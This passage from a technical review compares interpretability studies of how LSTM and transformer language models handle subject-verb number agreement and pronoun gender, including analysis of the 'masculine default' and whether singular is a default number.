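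Lu and colleagues also divided the second layer's part of the primary path among its 650 units. Units 125 and 337 had the most influence. Lakretz and colleagues number the second layer's units from 651, so these are their units 776 and 988.

### Removing the attractor's path

To test whether the paths matter for accuracy, Lu and colleagues let some parts of the network work normally and fixed the other gates and candidates at their average values. They used averages because a value of zero would shut the gates. The table gives the proportion of nounPP sentences that the network still got right:

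| Parts that work normally | SS | SP | PS | PP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| All except the second noun's path | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| All except the subject's path | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Only the subject's path | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The accuracies in the top row are lower than those Lakretz and colleagues report for the same network and templates, so the informative comparisons are those within the table.

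Fixing the second noun's path raises mean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.93. The whole gain comes from SP and PS, where this noun is an attractor. In PP, accuracy falls because the network loses the support of a second plural noun. Lu and colleagues changed only the attractor's path and left the rest of the network working, so this is more direct evidence that the attractor causes errors than GCD's pruned predictions provide.

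The subject's path is necessary, as accuracy drops to chance without it. It isn't sufficient to match the full network, because accuracy is only 70 per cent with that path alone. GCD's subject-only predictions are much more accurate, at 90.3 to 100 per cent on the same template. One likely reason is that GCD keeps the gate values from the actual sentence, while this test replaces them with averages. GCD also keeps every other route by which the subject's content reaches the verb.

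### Relative clauses

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) extended the comparison to relative clauses. It applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the Gulordava network, starting from the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, so a word's relevance measures its effect on the choice of number, not on the likelihood of a verb in general.

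Hao recorded how often the subject noun had the highest relevance of any word, ignoring the sign. The table gives these results in per cent, along with the network's accuracy:

| Sentence type | Example | Accuracy | Subject highest | Other noun highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 | 28 |
| Subject relative clause | The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 | 21 |
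| Object relative clause with "that" | The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 | 22 |
| Object relative clause without "that" | The officers the parents hate laugh | 57 | 20 | 29 |

The network handles subject relative clauses well. This agrees with Lakretz and colleagues' observation that unit 1150 stays active across such clauses. In object relative clauses, the other noun has more relevance than the subject on average, even when the network chooses the right verb. Hao concludes that the network can't handle this construction and that its slight advantage over chance comes from a shortcut.

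Linzen and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own LSTM. When one attractor came before the verb, the error rate was 3.2 per cent without a relative clause and 9.9 per cent with a relative clause. The rate reached 25 per cent when the clause had no introductory word such as "that".

Across ten sentence types, the network was more accurate on those where the subject was more often the most relevant word, with a correlation of 0.65. Hao takes this as evidence that the network matches verbs with their subjects. Ten data points are too few for a very firm conclusion, and in most types the subject is the most relevant word in only a minority of sentences.

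Determiners are part of the reason. "The" has no grammatical number, yet its relevance is often close to or higher than the noun's. Hao suggests that the capital letter helps the network find the subject, because "The" occurs almost only at the start of a sentence. When the test sentences began with lowercase "the" instead, accuracy fell from 84 to 65 per cent with prepositional phrases and from 87 to 68 per cent with subject relative clauses.

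The network can also get a verb's number from another verb. In "The farmers smile and swim", "smile" and "and" have high relevance. Copying the number of "smile" gives the right answer without going back to "farmers". In longer sentences like "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", a singular subject noun counts slightly against the singular verb, and "The" reverses this effect. This resembles GCD's finding that singular verbs rely on words without number.

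### Where the explanations differ

All four studies support the view that the subject's number usually reaches the verb and that attractors cause errors by adding competing information. The agreement between GCD and Hao's scores is weaker evidence than it may seem, because IN's treatment of gates comes from layer-wise relevance propagation. Ablation and the test with fixed paths are more independent, since both involve changing the network and observing its new predictions.

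The two methods measure different quantities, so their results for singular subjects don't necessarily conflict. GCD attributes a smaller contribution to singular subjects than to plural ones, while Lu and colleagues find that the grammatical number of singular subjects is slightly more concentrated on the primary path. Suppose that "boys" raises the plural verb's logit by 2.2 relative to the singular verb's, and "boy" lowers it by 0.2. If the network were linear, the vector halfway between the two nouns would raise it by 1.0. Each noun shifts the choice by 1.2 from that baseline towards its own number, so integrated gradients would assign them equal influence. GCD would give 2.2 for the plural and 0.2 for the singular, because it also counts the 1.0 effect that the two forms share.

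The disagreement over the two number units has a similar explanation. Lakretz and colleagues classify each unit as singular or plural because removing it harms only sentences with subjects of that number. Lu and colleagues find both units influential for both numbers. If unit 776 has a large value after a plural subject and a value close to zero after a singular one, setting it to zero changes little in singular sentences. Switching the subject from singular to plural would still change the unit's value, so a gradient-based method detects its influence in both cases.

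Lu and colleagues also found that the two units are the most influential in Simple sentences, even though removing either one does little harm there. Both results can be true if the short-distance units are enough to choose the verb when one of the two is missing. But Lu and colleagues also call the two units the only important ones over short distances, which is hard to reconcile with the damage from removing the other ten.

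### Agreement in current language models

Transformers have no cell state to carry the subject's number forward. Instead, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, can copy the number from the subject when the model predicts the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) traces this process in the transformer Pythia-1B. Ten units at the subject process its number, one attention head copies it to the last word before the verb, and eight further units there adjust the scores of the verb forms.

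Yao and colleagues tested these 18 units and the head by changing their activations. Replacing the activations with averages removed 78 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number moved the preference 83 per cent of the way to the other verb form. This shift fell to 42 per cent when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb, so the circuit explains some sentences better than others.

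The ten units at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns but respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. In Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the noun-number features that affected the verb marked the plural. Removing a plural feature generally had a stronger effect than adding one in the Pythia and Gemma models, but not in Llama. These results resemble GCD's finding that plural verbs depend on a plural noun while singular verbs depend less on their subject.

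Larger models may also represent grammatical number in a simple way. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations controls agreement. Reversing the activations along that direction makes the model use singular verbs with plural subjects and vice versa, even in freely generated text.

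In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared subject-verb agreement with other grammatical constructions in seven models. For each of 67 English constructions, they selected the 1 per cent of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The units selected for subject-verb agreement overlapped more with those for other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" and "the girl saw herself", than with those for unrelated constructions. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more of the units for subject-verb agreement. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average loss in individual models ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points.

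## Explaining which noun a pronoun refers to

Jumelet and colleagues also applied GCD to the Gulordava network's choice of pronouns. As in the monk and nun example, both "he" and "she" are acceptable after "The father likes the woman, because", so they asked which noun the network used as evidence for each pronoun.

### The sentences

The sentence templates come from WinoBias, a test set that Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). It tests whether programs that work out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing link pronouns to people more accurately when the pronoun fits a stereotype about the person's job. One such sentence might be "The driver thanked the nurse because she had treated the wound". A reader can tell from the treated wound that the pronoun refers to the nurse, and could tell equally well if it were "he".

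When a language model predicts the pronoun, it has read only "The driver thanked the nurse because". It hasn't reached that clue, so the pronoun could refer to either person.

Jumelet and colleagues made two sets of sentences. One uses nouns with an unambiguous gender, such as "king" and "bride". The other uses occupations taken from Zhao and colleagues, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which can apply to anyone but carry a gender stereotype. Each set has four conditions of 500 sentences, labelled by the gender of the subject, then the object: MM, MF, FM and FF. For example, "The father likes the woman, because" is an MF sentence.

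The code for this task in the diagnnose library makes "he" the target word and "she" the alternative in all four conditions, even FF. The percentages are therefore the proportion of sentences in which "he" scores higher than "she", not accuracies.

### What each noun contributes

For each noun, Jumelet and colleagues subtracted its relative contribution to "she" from its relative contribution to "he", so a positive difference means the noun contributes relatively more to "he". In MF and FM sentences with unambiguous nouns, the differences were positive for male nouns and negative for female nouns, whether the nouns were subjects or objects.

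The differences were larger for female nouns. Jumelet and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's intercepts, which are 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Because the higher intercept favors "he", the network needs stronger evidence to predict "she".

Dividing by the logits may exaggerate the effect, because a noun that adds the same amount to both pronouns' logits appears to favour "she" whenever "he" has the higher logit.

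Words for stereotypically male jobs pushed the model towards "he" even more strongly than unambiguously male nouns did, while words for stereotypically female jobs did not push it towards "she". The other words before the pronoun also pushed it slightly towards "he".

### How often "he" wins

Using pruned predictions avoids the division. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scores higher, first for the full network and then for the contribution of one noun and its determiner. The columns marked "no intercept" leave out the decoder's intercepts.

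| Nouns | Condition | Full network | Subject only | Subject only, no intercept | Object only | Object only, no intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | MM | 100 | 100 | 93.2 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Unambiguous | MF | 58.6 | 100 | 86.4 | 47.2 | 0.8 |
| Unambiguous | FM | 37.0 | 29.2 | 0.6 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Unambiguous | FF | 1.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 88.8 | 1.2 |
| Stereotyped | MM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
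| Stereotyped | MF | 94.6 | 100 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 84.0 |
| Stereotyped | FM | 88.8 | 90.6 | 77.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Stereotyped | FF | 84.6 | 92.8 | 75.6 | 97.4 | 84.0 |

Without the decoder's intercepts, the subject's part favours "he" in 86.4 per cent of the unambiguous MF sentences, and the object's part favours "she" in 99.2 per cent. The intercepts add 1.66 more to "he" than to "she", which multiplies the odds of "he" by about 5.3. When they are included, the subject's part always favours "he", but the object's part still favours "she" in 52.8 per cent of sentences, those where it favoured "she" by more than 1.66 without them.

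The full network can end up near a tie. In an invented sentence where "father" favours "he" by 0.8 and "woman" favours "she" by 1.9, "she" leads by 1.1, but the intercepts turn this into a lead of 0.56 for "he". The rest of the sentence also contributes, so either pronoun could win. In the MF sentences, "he" wins 58.6 per cent of the time.

In the FF row, the full network favours "she" in 98.8 per cent of sentences, even though each female noun on its own, with the intercepts included, usually leaves "he" ahead. The two nouns together can outweigh the intercepts' bias of 1.66 towards "he" even when neither can alone, for example if each favours "she" by 1.2.

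A female noun's own part also favours "she" more often when the other noun is male. With the intercepts included, a female subject's part favours "she" in 70.8 per cent of FM sentences but only 22.8 per cent of FF sentences. This may be due to the activation shares. A tanh with two inputs of 2 has an output of 0.999, so each input gets a share of about 0.5. In the earlier example with inputs 2 and −1, the 2 got 1.244. When two nouns push a unit in the same direction, its limited output is divided between them, so the score of "bride" depends partly on the other noun in the sentence.

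The sizes of these effects also depend on how GCD treats the intercepts inside the LSTM. When Jumelet and colleagues put the intercepts first in every order, the object-only figure for MF fell from 47.2 to 31.2 per cent and the subject-only figure for FM fell from 29.2 to 6.2 per cent. Both changes favour "she", so the overall pattern stays the same. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a second language model, by Józefowicz and colleagues.

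### Occupations

For occupations, the full network prefers "he" in at least 84.6 per cent of sentences in every condition. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that it treats stereotypically male jobs as male but not stereotypically female jobs as female. Its tendency to fall back on "he" is part of what they call its masculine default.

The stereotype still has an effect, since the share of sentences where "he" is more probable than "she" falls from 100 per cent in MM to 84.6 per cent in FF. So "nurse" may shift the network towards "she" compared with "doctor", even if its contribution still favours "he". The choice of zero point affects whether that contribution counts as male or female, but not the difference between the two jobs.

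The list of occupations may also weaken the effect. Zhao and colleagues divided 40 occupations by the proportion of women in US labour statistics. Secretaries are 95 per cent women and nurses 90 per cent, but editors are only 52 per cent and accountants 61 per cent. If Jumelet and colleagues sampled from the whole list, some of their "female" jobs were only weakly stereotyped.

Another possible reason is that job titles in general occur more often in text about men. Zhao and colleagues found that in OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts used to train coreference programs, mentions of men were more than twice as likely to contain a job title as mentions of women. The Gulordava network learned from Wikipedia, but a similar imbalance there could make even "nurse" a weak sign of "he".

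### Gender association and reference

Jumelet and colleagues conclude from the unambiguous sentences that the network successfully resolves its pronouns, because male nouns contribute to "he" and female nouns to "she". This shows that the pronoun depends on the gender of earlier nouns. It shows that the network has connected "he" with "father" as the same person only if we also assume that a noun that makes a pronoun more likely is the noun the pronoun refers to.

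A word can make a pronoun more likely through association alone, even when the pronoun doesn't refer to it. After "The father paid for the wedding dress, because", the word "dress" could make "she" more likely, since the two often appear in the same passages, but "she" can't refer to the dress. Similarly, in the experiment's occupation sentences, the words between the nouns and before the pronoun contributed slightly more to "he", although none of them names a person.

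A network could produce much of the upper half of the table without tracking which noun a pronoun refers to. It could simply raise the score of "he" after each male word and the score of "she" after each female word. GCD would then attribute the prediction of "he" to "father" and the prediction of "she" to "woman". The network would predict "he" in MM sentences and "she" in FF sentences, and the two pronouns would have similar scores in the mixed conditions.

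The full network slightly favours the pronoun that matches the subject's gender, predicting it in 58.6 per cent of MF sentences and 63.0 per cent of FM sentences. This counts against the simplest kind of association, in which the nearest gendered noun always determines the pronoun. But a network could show the same preference without working out which noun the pronoun refers to, by giving more weight to the first noun.

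The results for stereotypically male jobs fit word association better than tracking of the referent's gender. A network that tracked gender should get at least as much evidence for "he" from "father", which guarantees a male referent, as from "carpenter", which only makes one likely. Yet without the decoder's intercepts, the subject favours "he" in 86.4 to 93.2 per cent of sentences with unambiguously male subjects and 99.6 to 100 per cent of those with stereotypically male ones. Perhaps words like "father" often occur near "mother" and "daughter", and therefore near "she".

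Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, tried to separate agreement from reference in a different LSTM. They trained a small classifier on the LSTM's hidden states to find a pronoun's antecedent, the expression it refers back to, among the 60 preceding words. The classifier succeeded for 64.8 per cent of pronouns, compared with 61.3 per cent for always choosing an earlier occurrence of the same pronoun.

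When the classifier chose a noun phrase for a singular pronoun, it picked a singular one 97.7 per cent of the time, but only 66.3 per cent of those singular choices were correct antecedents. The hidden states contain some information about reference, but Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that language models capture grammatical agreement much better. Such a network could match a pronoun's gender to an earlier noun without reliably identifying the person the pronoun refers to.

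### Sentences that fix the referent

A decisive test needs sentences where something other than gender identifies the referent, each paired with a version in which the two nouns are exchanged. If the network tracks reference, the pronoun it predicts should change gender along with the referent. Simple associations between words and pronouns should largely cancel out, because both versions contain the same words.

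Some verbs can suggest which noun a pronoun refers to. English speakers overwhelmingly take "she" to mean Sally in "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", but Mary when the verb is "feared". Davis and van Schijndel (2020) used this difference in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* to test 25 LSTMs, each with two layers of 400 units. They combined 246 verbs, whose effects on human readers were known, with 14 pairs of nouns such as "man" and "woman". Using both orders of each pair gave 6,888 sentences.

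The verb hardly affected the probabilities the LSTMs gave to pronouns. The only difference was for male pronouns that matched the subject. It was 0.02 bits, or about 1.4 per cent of a pronoun's probability, and Davis and van Schijndel judged it spurious. Verbs that pointed to the subject affected the predictions of TransformerXL, a transformer trained on the same text, but verbs that pointed to the object did not. GPT-2 XL, trained on far more text, followed the human pattern in both cases.

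This is the strongest evidence against treating the GCD results as proof of reference. Davis and van Schijndel's LSTMs are similar in structure to the Gulordava network and also favoured male pronouns. But the test covers only what the networks learned about verbs, so they might respond to other clues.

The original WinoBias sentences contain such a clue after the pronoun. A unidirectional model can use it if the researcher supplies both versions of the complete sentence and compares their probabilities. *John praised Mary because he?* (Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard, 2021) used this approach with GPT models for sentences like "John praised Mary because she had done well". Across six transformers, those more sensitive to the verb's usual preference for one person made more errors when the stated reason pointed to the other.

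Association can interfere even in a program built to find referents. On WinoBias sentences with a clue after the pronoun, a neural coreference system had an F1 score of 76.0 when the correct link matched the stereotype and 49.4 when it did not. F1 penalises both missed and wrong links. The scores were 88.7 and 75.2, respectively, on another template, where sentence structure also helped to identify the referent. Zhao and colleagues could measure this interference because they knew the correct referent in every sentence.

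*Robust Pronoun Use Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) tested whether 37 language models correctly reused a pronoun that had been specified for a person. Adding one distracting sentence with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 per cent on average.

Grammar can determine which noun a pronoun refers to before the pronoun appears. In "The father said that the woman had blamed herself", the reflexive "herself" must refer to the woman. In "The father said that the woman had blamed him", "him" can refer to the father but not the woman. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) used this contrast to test the transformer BERT. In both constructions, BERT's representation of the pronoun was more similar to one built from the word vectors of the pronoun and its antecedent than to one built from those of the pronoun and the other noun. The design also controls for word position, because the antecedent and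 the other noun swap places between the two constructions.

A researcher could apply GCD to the same contrast in an LSTM by comparing "herself" with "himself", and "him" with "her", after "The father said that the woman had blamed". A network that tracked reference should favour "herself" and "him", whereas one that merely added up gender associations should favour the same gender in both pairs, unless it also had fixed preferences for particular pronouns, which exchanging the nouns would reveal. Because "her" could also begin a phrase such as "her brother", the researcher would need to add a full stop after each pronoun and compare the probabilities of the complete sentences. GCD could then measure whether "father" contributes more to "him" than to "her" without giving the same advantage to "himself" over "herself".

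## Are singular and masculine the network's defaults?

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the Gulordava network has two defaults: it predicts a singular verb or a masculine pronoun unless the sentence supplies enough evidence for a plural verb or "she". They locate these defaults in the network's learned weights and call the effect default reasoning. Their argument has three premises:

1. The intercepts alone favour singular verbs and "he".
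2. Without the intercepts, singular subjects often fail to produce singular verbs, while plural subjects still produce plural ones.
3. The frequency of words in the training text can't explain both preferences.

The evidence for the two defaults is uneven. All three premises matter for number, because the network favours the singular verb form even though it is rarer. Jumelet and colleagues report no test of the second premise for gender, and the default masculine pronoun is also the more frequent one.

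### What the intercepts predict by themselves

The first two premises rest on pruned predictions with two interaction sets: INTERCEPT*, which has no word in focus, and ¬INTERCEPT, here applied to the subject. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb scores higher, with and without the decoder's intercepts:

| Condition | INTERCEPT* | INTERCEPT*, no decoder intercepts | ¬INTERCEPT | ¬INTERCEPT, no decoder intercepts |
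|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 97.3 | 100 | 69.7 | 86.3 |
| Simple, plural | 32.7 | 7.7 | 100 | 100 |
| nounPP SS | 99.8 | 99.8 | 72.7 | 88.7 |
| nounPP SP | 98.8 | 99.8 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| nounPP PS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| nounPP PP | 7.0 | 0.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| namePP SS | 99.4 | 100 | 76.2 | 90.9 |
| namePP PS | 1.3 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The 0.0 for nounPP PS means that the singular verb scored higher in every sentence, although the subject was plural. For pronouns, INTERCEPT* favours "he" in every sentence in all eight conditions. This is partly due to the decoder's intercepts, which also favour "he". Without them, "he" scores higher in 92.2 to 98.0 per cent of the sentences with unambiguous nouns and 84.8 to 91.0 per cent of those with occupations. The first premise therefore holds as a description of the scores.

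INTERCEPT* doesn't isolate the intercepts completely, because the words still set the gates. In Simple sentences, it favours the singular verb 97.3 per cent of the time after a singular subject and 67.3 per cent after a plural one. The two figures would be about the same if the sentence had no effect on this part of the decomposition.

An intercept-only score also needn't match what the network would predict after an uninformative sentence. The network always receives a word vector, and training adjusted the intercepts to work together with the inputs from words.

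A default usually means what the network predicts when the input gives no evidence for either category, which could be tested directly. "Sheep" and "deer" are the same in the singular and plural, so an analyst could compare the network's predictions for "greets" and "greet" after "The sheep near the deer". Another option is to use the vector halfway between "boy" and "boys", which Lu and colleagues used as a noun without number. A clear preference for singular verbs in these tests would support a singular default without depending on how GCD divides credit.

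For gender, the occupation sentences come close to a test on neutral input, and the full network preferred "he" in most of them. The job titles carry stereotypes, so the input isn't perfectly neutral, but the result is evidence about the network's actual predictions. There is no similar evidence for the claim that singular is the default number.

### What remains without the intercepts

Removing the intercept products lowers accuracy for singular subjects and barely changes it for plural subjects. In nounPP SP, the subject's full contribution under IN gives the right verb in 90.3 per cent of sentences, and ¬INTERCEPT gives it in 60.5 per cent. In nounPP PS, both figures are 100 per cent. Jumelet and colleagues take this to confirm that singular verbs depend on the intercepts.

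The decoder accounts for part of the gap. Its intercepts favour plural verbs on average, and ¬INTERCEPT leaves them in place while shrinking the contribution that has to overcome them. Without the decoder's intercepts, accuracy in nounPP SP falls from 99.3 per cent under IN to 83.5 per cent under ¬INTERCEPT, a loss of 15.8 points, compared with 29.8 when they are included. An asymmetry remains, since plural subjects stay at 99.9 or 100 per cent on the same measure.

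¬INTERCEPT can shrink the subject's content severely. Suppose a forget gate's intercept and a word after the subject each add 1 to its input, so the gate's value is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. If the intercept comes first in the calculation of the activation shares, its share is 0.731 and the word's is 0.150. Over three such words, the network keeps $0.881^3$, or 68 per cent, of the subject's content, whereas ¬INTERCEPT keeps $0.150^3$, or 0.3 per cent. A test that shrinks the subject's content this much reveals little about how the network uses it.

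¬INTERCEPT can even reverse the content's sign, as in the earlier forget step, where the phrase's 0.8 becomes −0.305. Content that favoured a plural verb would then favour a singular one.

### The order of the intercepts

The second premise is therefore sensitive to how much of each gate is attributed to the intercept. Jumelet and colleagues report results both with the intercept first and with all orders, and the intercept-only results barely differ between the two. With the intercept first, INTERCEPT* favours the singular verb in every sentence with a singular subject and in 92.7 to 100 per cent of those with a plural one.

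The results for ¬INTERCEPT change drastically. For singular subjects in Simple sentences, accuracy is 69.7 per cent with all orders and 7.7 per cent with the intercept first. Plural accuracy falls too, from 100 to 65.7 per cent. It helps to convert the accuracies into the percentage of sentences in which the singular verb wins:

| Sentences | All orders, singular subject | All orders, plural subject | Intercept first, singular subject | Intercept first, plural subject |
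|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69.7 | 0 | 7.7 | 34.3 |
| nounPP, nouns differ | 60.5 | 0 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| nounPP, nouns match | 72.7 | 0.2 | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| namePP | 76.2 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 18.0 |

With all orders, what remains of the subject's contribution still separates singular from plural subjects. With the intercept first, the singular verb scores higher slightly more often after a plural subject than after a singular one. Singular sentences lose more accuracy than plural ones under both calculations, so Jumelet and colleagues write that the pattern is the same. But the intercept-first figures look more like a general preference for plural verbs combined with a subject that no longer conveys its number, which makes them poor evidence that singular subjects in particular need the intercepts.

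The all-orders figures support the second premise better, and there are good reasons to prefer that calculation. Still, a conclusion about what the weights encode shouldn't depend this much on a convention for dividing up a sigmoid. Lu and colleagues raise a related doubt about ablation. Setting a unit to zero assumes that zero is neutral between singular and plural, but they point out that the network may represent the neutral state differently in different gates. Removing the intercept products makes a similar assumption about what a gate would be like without its intercept.

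### Does word frequency explain the defaults?

In the network's training text, the plural forms of the test verbs are over five times as common as the singular forms, and "he" is nearly four times as common as "she". The supposed default is the rarer form for number but the more common form for gender. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default doesn't follow directly from frequency and probably depends on the phenomenon, though they say testing this would take a wider range of models.

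Word frequency can explain at least part of the preference for masculine pronouns. "He" is four times as common as "she" in the training text, so a model based only on this ratio would give "he" a logit higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The difference between the decoder's intercepts is 1.66. The gates add to the preference, but the masculine default is unsurprising given this training text.

The verb counts are harder to interpret, because "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". The relevant counts for "The boy near the car" are how often each form follows a similar subject. In an invented corpus, "greet" occurs 500 times and "greets" 100 times, but 450 of the occurrences of "greet" follow words such as "to", "will" or "I". Elsewhere, "greets" occurs twice as often as "greet", although it occurs only a fifth as often overall.

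This suggests a simpler account of the singular default. The decoder's intercepts apply in every context, so they can reflect the high overall frequency of "greet". The LSTM has to correct for this wherever a noun subject makes "greets" plausible. Some of that correction could come from the intercepts in its gates and candidates, which would then favour the singular to balance a decoder that favours the plural. The balance isn't exact, since INTERCEPT* still produces singular verbs when the decoder's intercepts are included. Nobody has tested this account, and it doesn't explain the masculine default, where both sets of intercepts favour "he".

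Lu and colleagues, using the same network and test sentences, suggest that the default is plural instead. They write that the frequent plural verb forms may provide a "default signal", which would explain why the influence of plural subjects is less concentrated on its main path. A plural default fits the decoder's intercepts, but their method can't establish it, because a constant preference for either verb form cancels out of its scores.

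The effect of frequency can also be studied by tracking models through training. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) followed small transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size. Early in training, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject. For the other verbs they preferred the plural, such as "admire" over "admires". In both cases they preferred the more frequent form. The models next became sensitive to the noun just before the verb, so attractors lowered their accuracy. Accuracy then improved in all conditions.

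So these transformers did begin with defaults based on frequency, but the default number depended on the verb. The same could be true of the Gulordava network's decoder. Jumelet and colleagues tested verbs like "greet". Comparing "is" with "are" would check the balancing account, which is wrong if the gates favour the singular even where it is already the more common form.

### English and Dutch, with and without attention

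Kersten and colleagues provide the closest thing to a replication. They trained two kinds of language model on Wikipedia text, each in English and in Dutch. One is an LSTM like the Gulordava network. The other, the single-headed attention RNN (SHA-RNN), also has LSTMs at its core but adds an attention layer that can draw on earlier positions. They applied GCD to all four models, with extra rules for the operations that the LSTM lacks.

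The models predict text about equally well. In English, the LSTM had a perplexity of 56.24 and the SHA-RNN 53.25. In Dutch, the figures were 34.24 and 32.54. The test sentences follow five templates. Three are the familiar Simple, nounPP and namePP, and the other two put a second subject and verb later in the sentence, as in "The boy greets and the mothers miss" and "The boy thinks that the mothers at the car miss".

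Besides accuracy, Kersten and colleagues measured what they call subject attribution. For each sentence, they compared the subject's contribution to the correct verb form with its contribution to the wrong one, and counted how often the correct form got more. They expected this in a model with a good grasp of agreement. The nounPP sentences with an attractor gave these percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, SP | Accuracy, PS | Subject attribution, SP | Subject attribution, PS |
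|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 54.8 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 54.6 |
| English SHA-RNN | 83.8 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 8.8 |
| Dutch LSTM | 94.7 | 98.5 | 48.3 | 70.0 |
| Dutch SHA-RNN | 95.2 | 91.5 | 82.0 | 20.7 |

In the English SHA-RNN, a singular subject contributes more to the singular verb than to the plural verb in 93.5 per cent of sentences. A plural subject contributes more to the plural verb in only 8.8 per cent, so it also contributes more to the singular verb in roughly 91 per cent. The network still usually predicts the correct verb for both. The pattern is even more extreme in sentences like "The boy thinks that the mothers at the car miss", where singular subjects contribute more to the correct verb in 99.8 to 100 per cent of cases and plural subjects in 2.3 to 5.0 per cent.

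Kersten and colleagues compare this with the default reasoning reported in 2019, but note that they found no matching preference for singular verbs in their accuracy results. They say all the models performed well on both singular and plural, and they do not settle what causes the attributions. Their conclusion still states that the SHA-RNNs behaved as if they applied default reasoning.

In the paper's results, the English LSTM is right 93.3 per cent of the time when a plural subject is followed by a singular attractor (PS), but only 54.8 per cent of the time when a singular subject is followed by a plural attractor (SP). In the longer sentences with "thinks that", SP accuracy drops to between 43.7 and 46.3 per cent, while PS accuracy is between 95.8 and 97.0 per cent. If these errors reveal any default, it is the plural, even though the subject's scores lean towards the singular.

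The attributions also differ from those for the Gulordava network, where the contribution of a plural subject favoured the plural verb in 100 per cent of nounPP PS sentences, with or without the decoder's intercepts. In the English LSTM of 2021, which has nearly the same design, the figure is 54.6 per cent. Both results could be described as a singular preference, but in 2019 it appeared in the intercepts and plural subjects overcame it, while in 2021 it appears in the contribution of the subject itself.

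The balancing account might explain why English subjects of both numbers often favour "greets", because a rare verb form with a low decoder intercept needs larger contributions from the words. The Dutch results make this explanation less convincing. The Dutch plural form is also the infinitive, so by the same reasoning the scores should favour the singular, but the Dutch LSTM's scores lean slightly towards the plural.

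In the English LSTM, plural subjects favour the plural verb in only 35.7 per cent of Simple sentences, such as "The boys greet", but in 87.2 per cent of cases where the plural subject comes in the second half of a sentence like "The boy greets and the mothers miss". The verb directly follows its subject in both cases. A default fixed in the weights and equally strong everywhere wouldn't produce this difference, so the lean towards the singular must also depend at least partly on the preceding words.

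### Singular as the unmarked number

A singular default would have a parallel in linguistics, where many researchers treat the singular as the unmarked number, the one a language uses when nothing requires another. Solinsky and Pakhomov trace the idea to a generalisation that Joseph Greenberg published in 1963, which says that where word order suspends number agreement between noun and verb, the verb comes first and is singular.

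Some languages often use the singular as a default. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, counted verb forms in annotated texts to find out which languages require agreement. In Turkish, a plural noun before its verb took a singular verb 83.9 per cent of the time, while a singular noun took a plural verb only 2.5 per cent of the time. Arabic verbs don't inflect for the plural when they precede the subject.

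The parallel with English is less exact because nouns add an ending in the plural, while present-tense verbs add "-s" in the singular. The singular is therefore the simpler form of the noun, but the plural "greet" is the simpler form of the verb, as well as the more frequent one. An unmarked singular could explain why plural nouns have a stronger influence than singular nouns, but not why the intercepts favour the verb with the extra ending.

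The ablation study by Lakretz and colleagues also limits how far singular can be considered the Gulordava network's default. The network relies on unit 988 for singular subjects, so it stores singular number rather than treating it as the absence of plural, at least when a plural attractor comes between the subject and the verb.

### Defaults in current models

The best recent evidence on number comes from Solinsky and Pakhomov, who found an output feature in Pythia-70M that promotes singular verbs by default. A plural noun affects the verb mainly by suppressing this feature, and the features that directly promote plural verbs matter less. This is close to what Jumelet and colleagues described in 2019, but Solinsky and Pakhomov also identified a mechanism and supported it with interventions.

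The size of the effect varies by model. In nounPP sentences, removing the strongest plural feature from a plural noun moved Pythia-70M 63 per cent of the way to its preference after a singular noun. Adding the feature to a singular noun moved it only 26 per cent of the way in the other direction. The figures were 47 and 25 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, but 33 and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not determine what activates the singular feature. They think the asymmetry probably comes from human language rather than from how a network learns.

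Studies of gender in current models look at outputs, so they can reveal a default but can't trace it to particular weights. Several find one that favours men:

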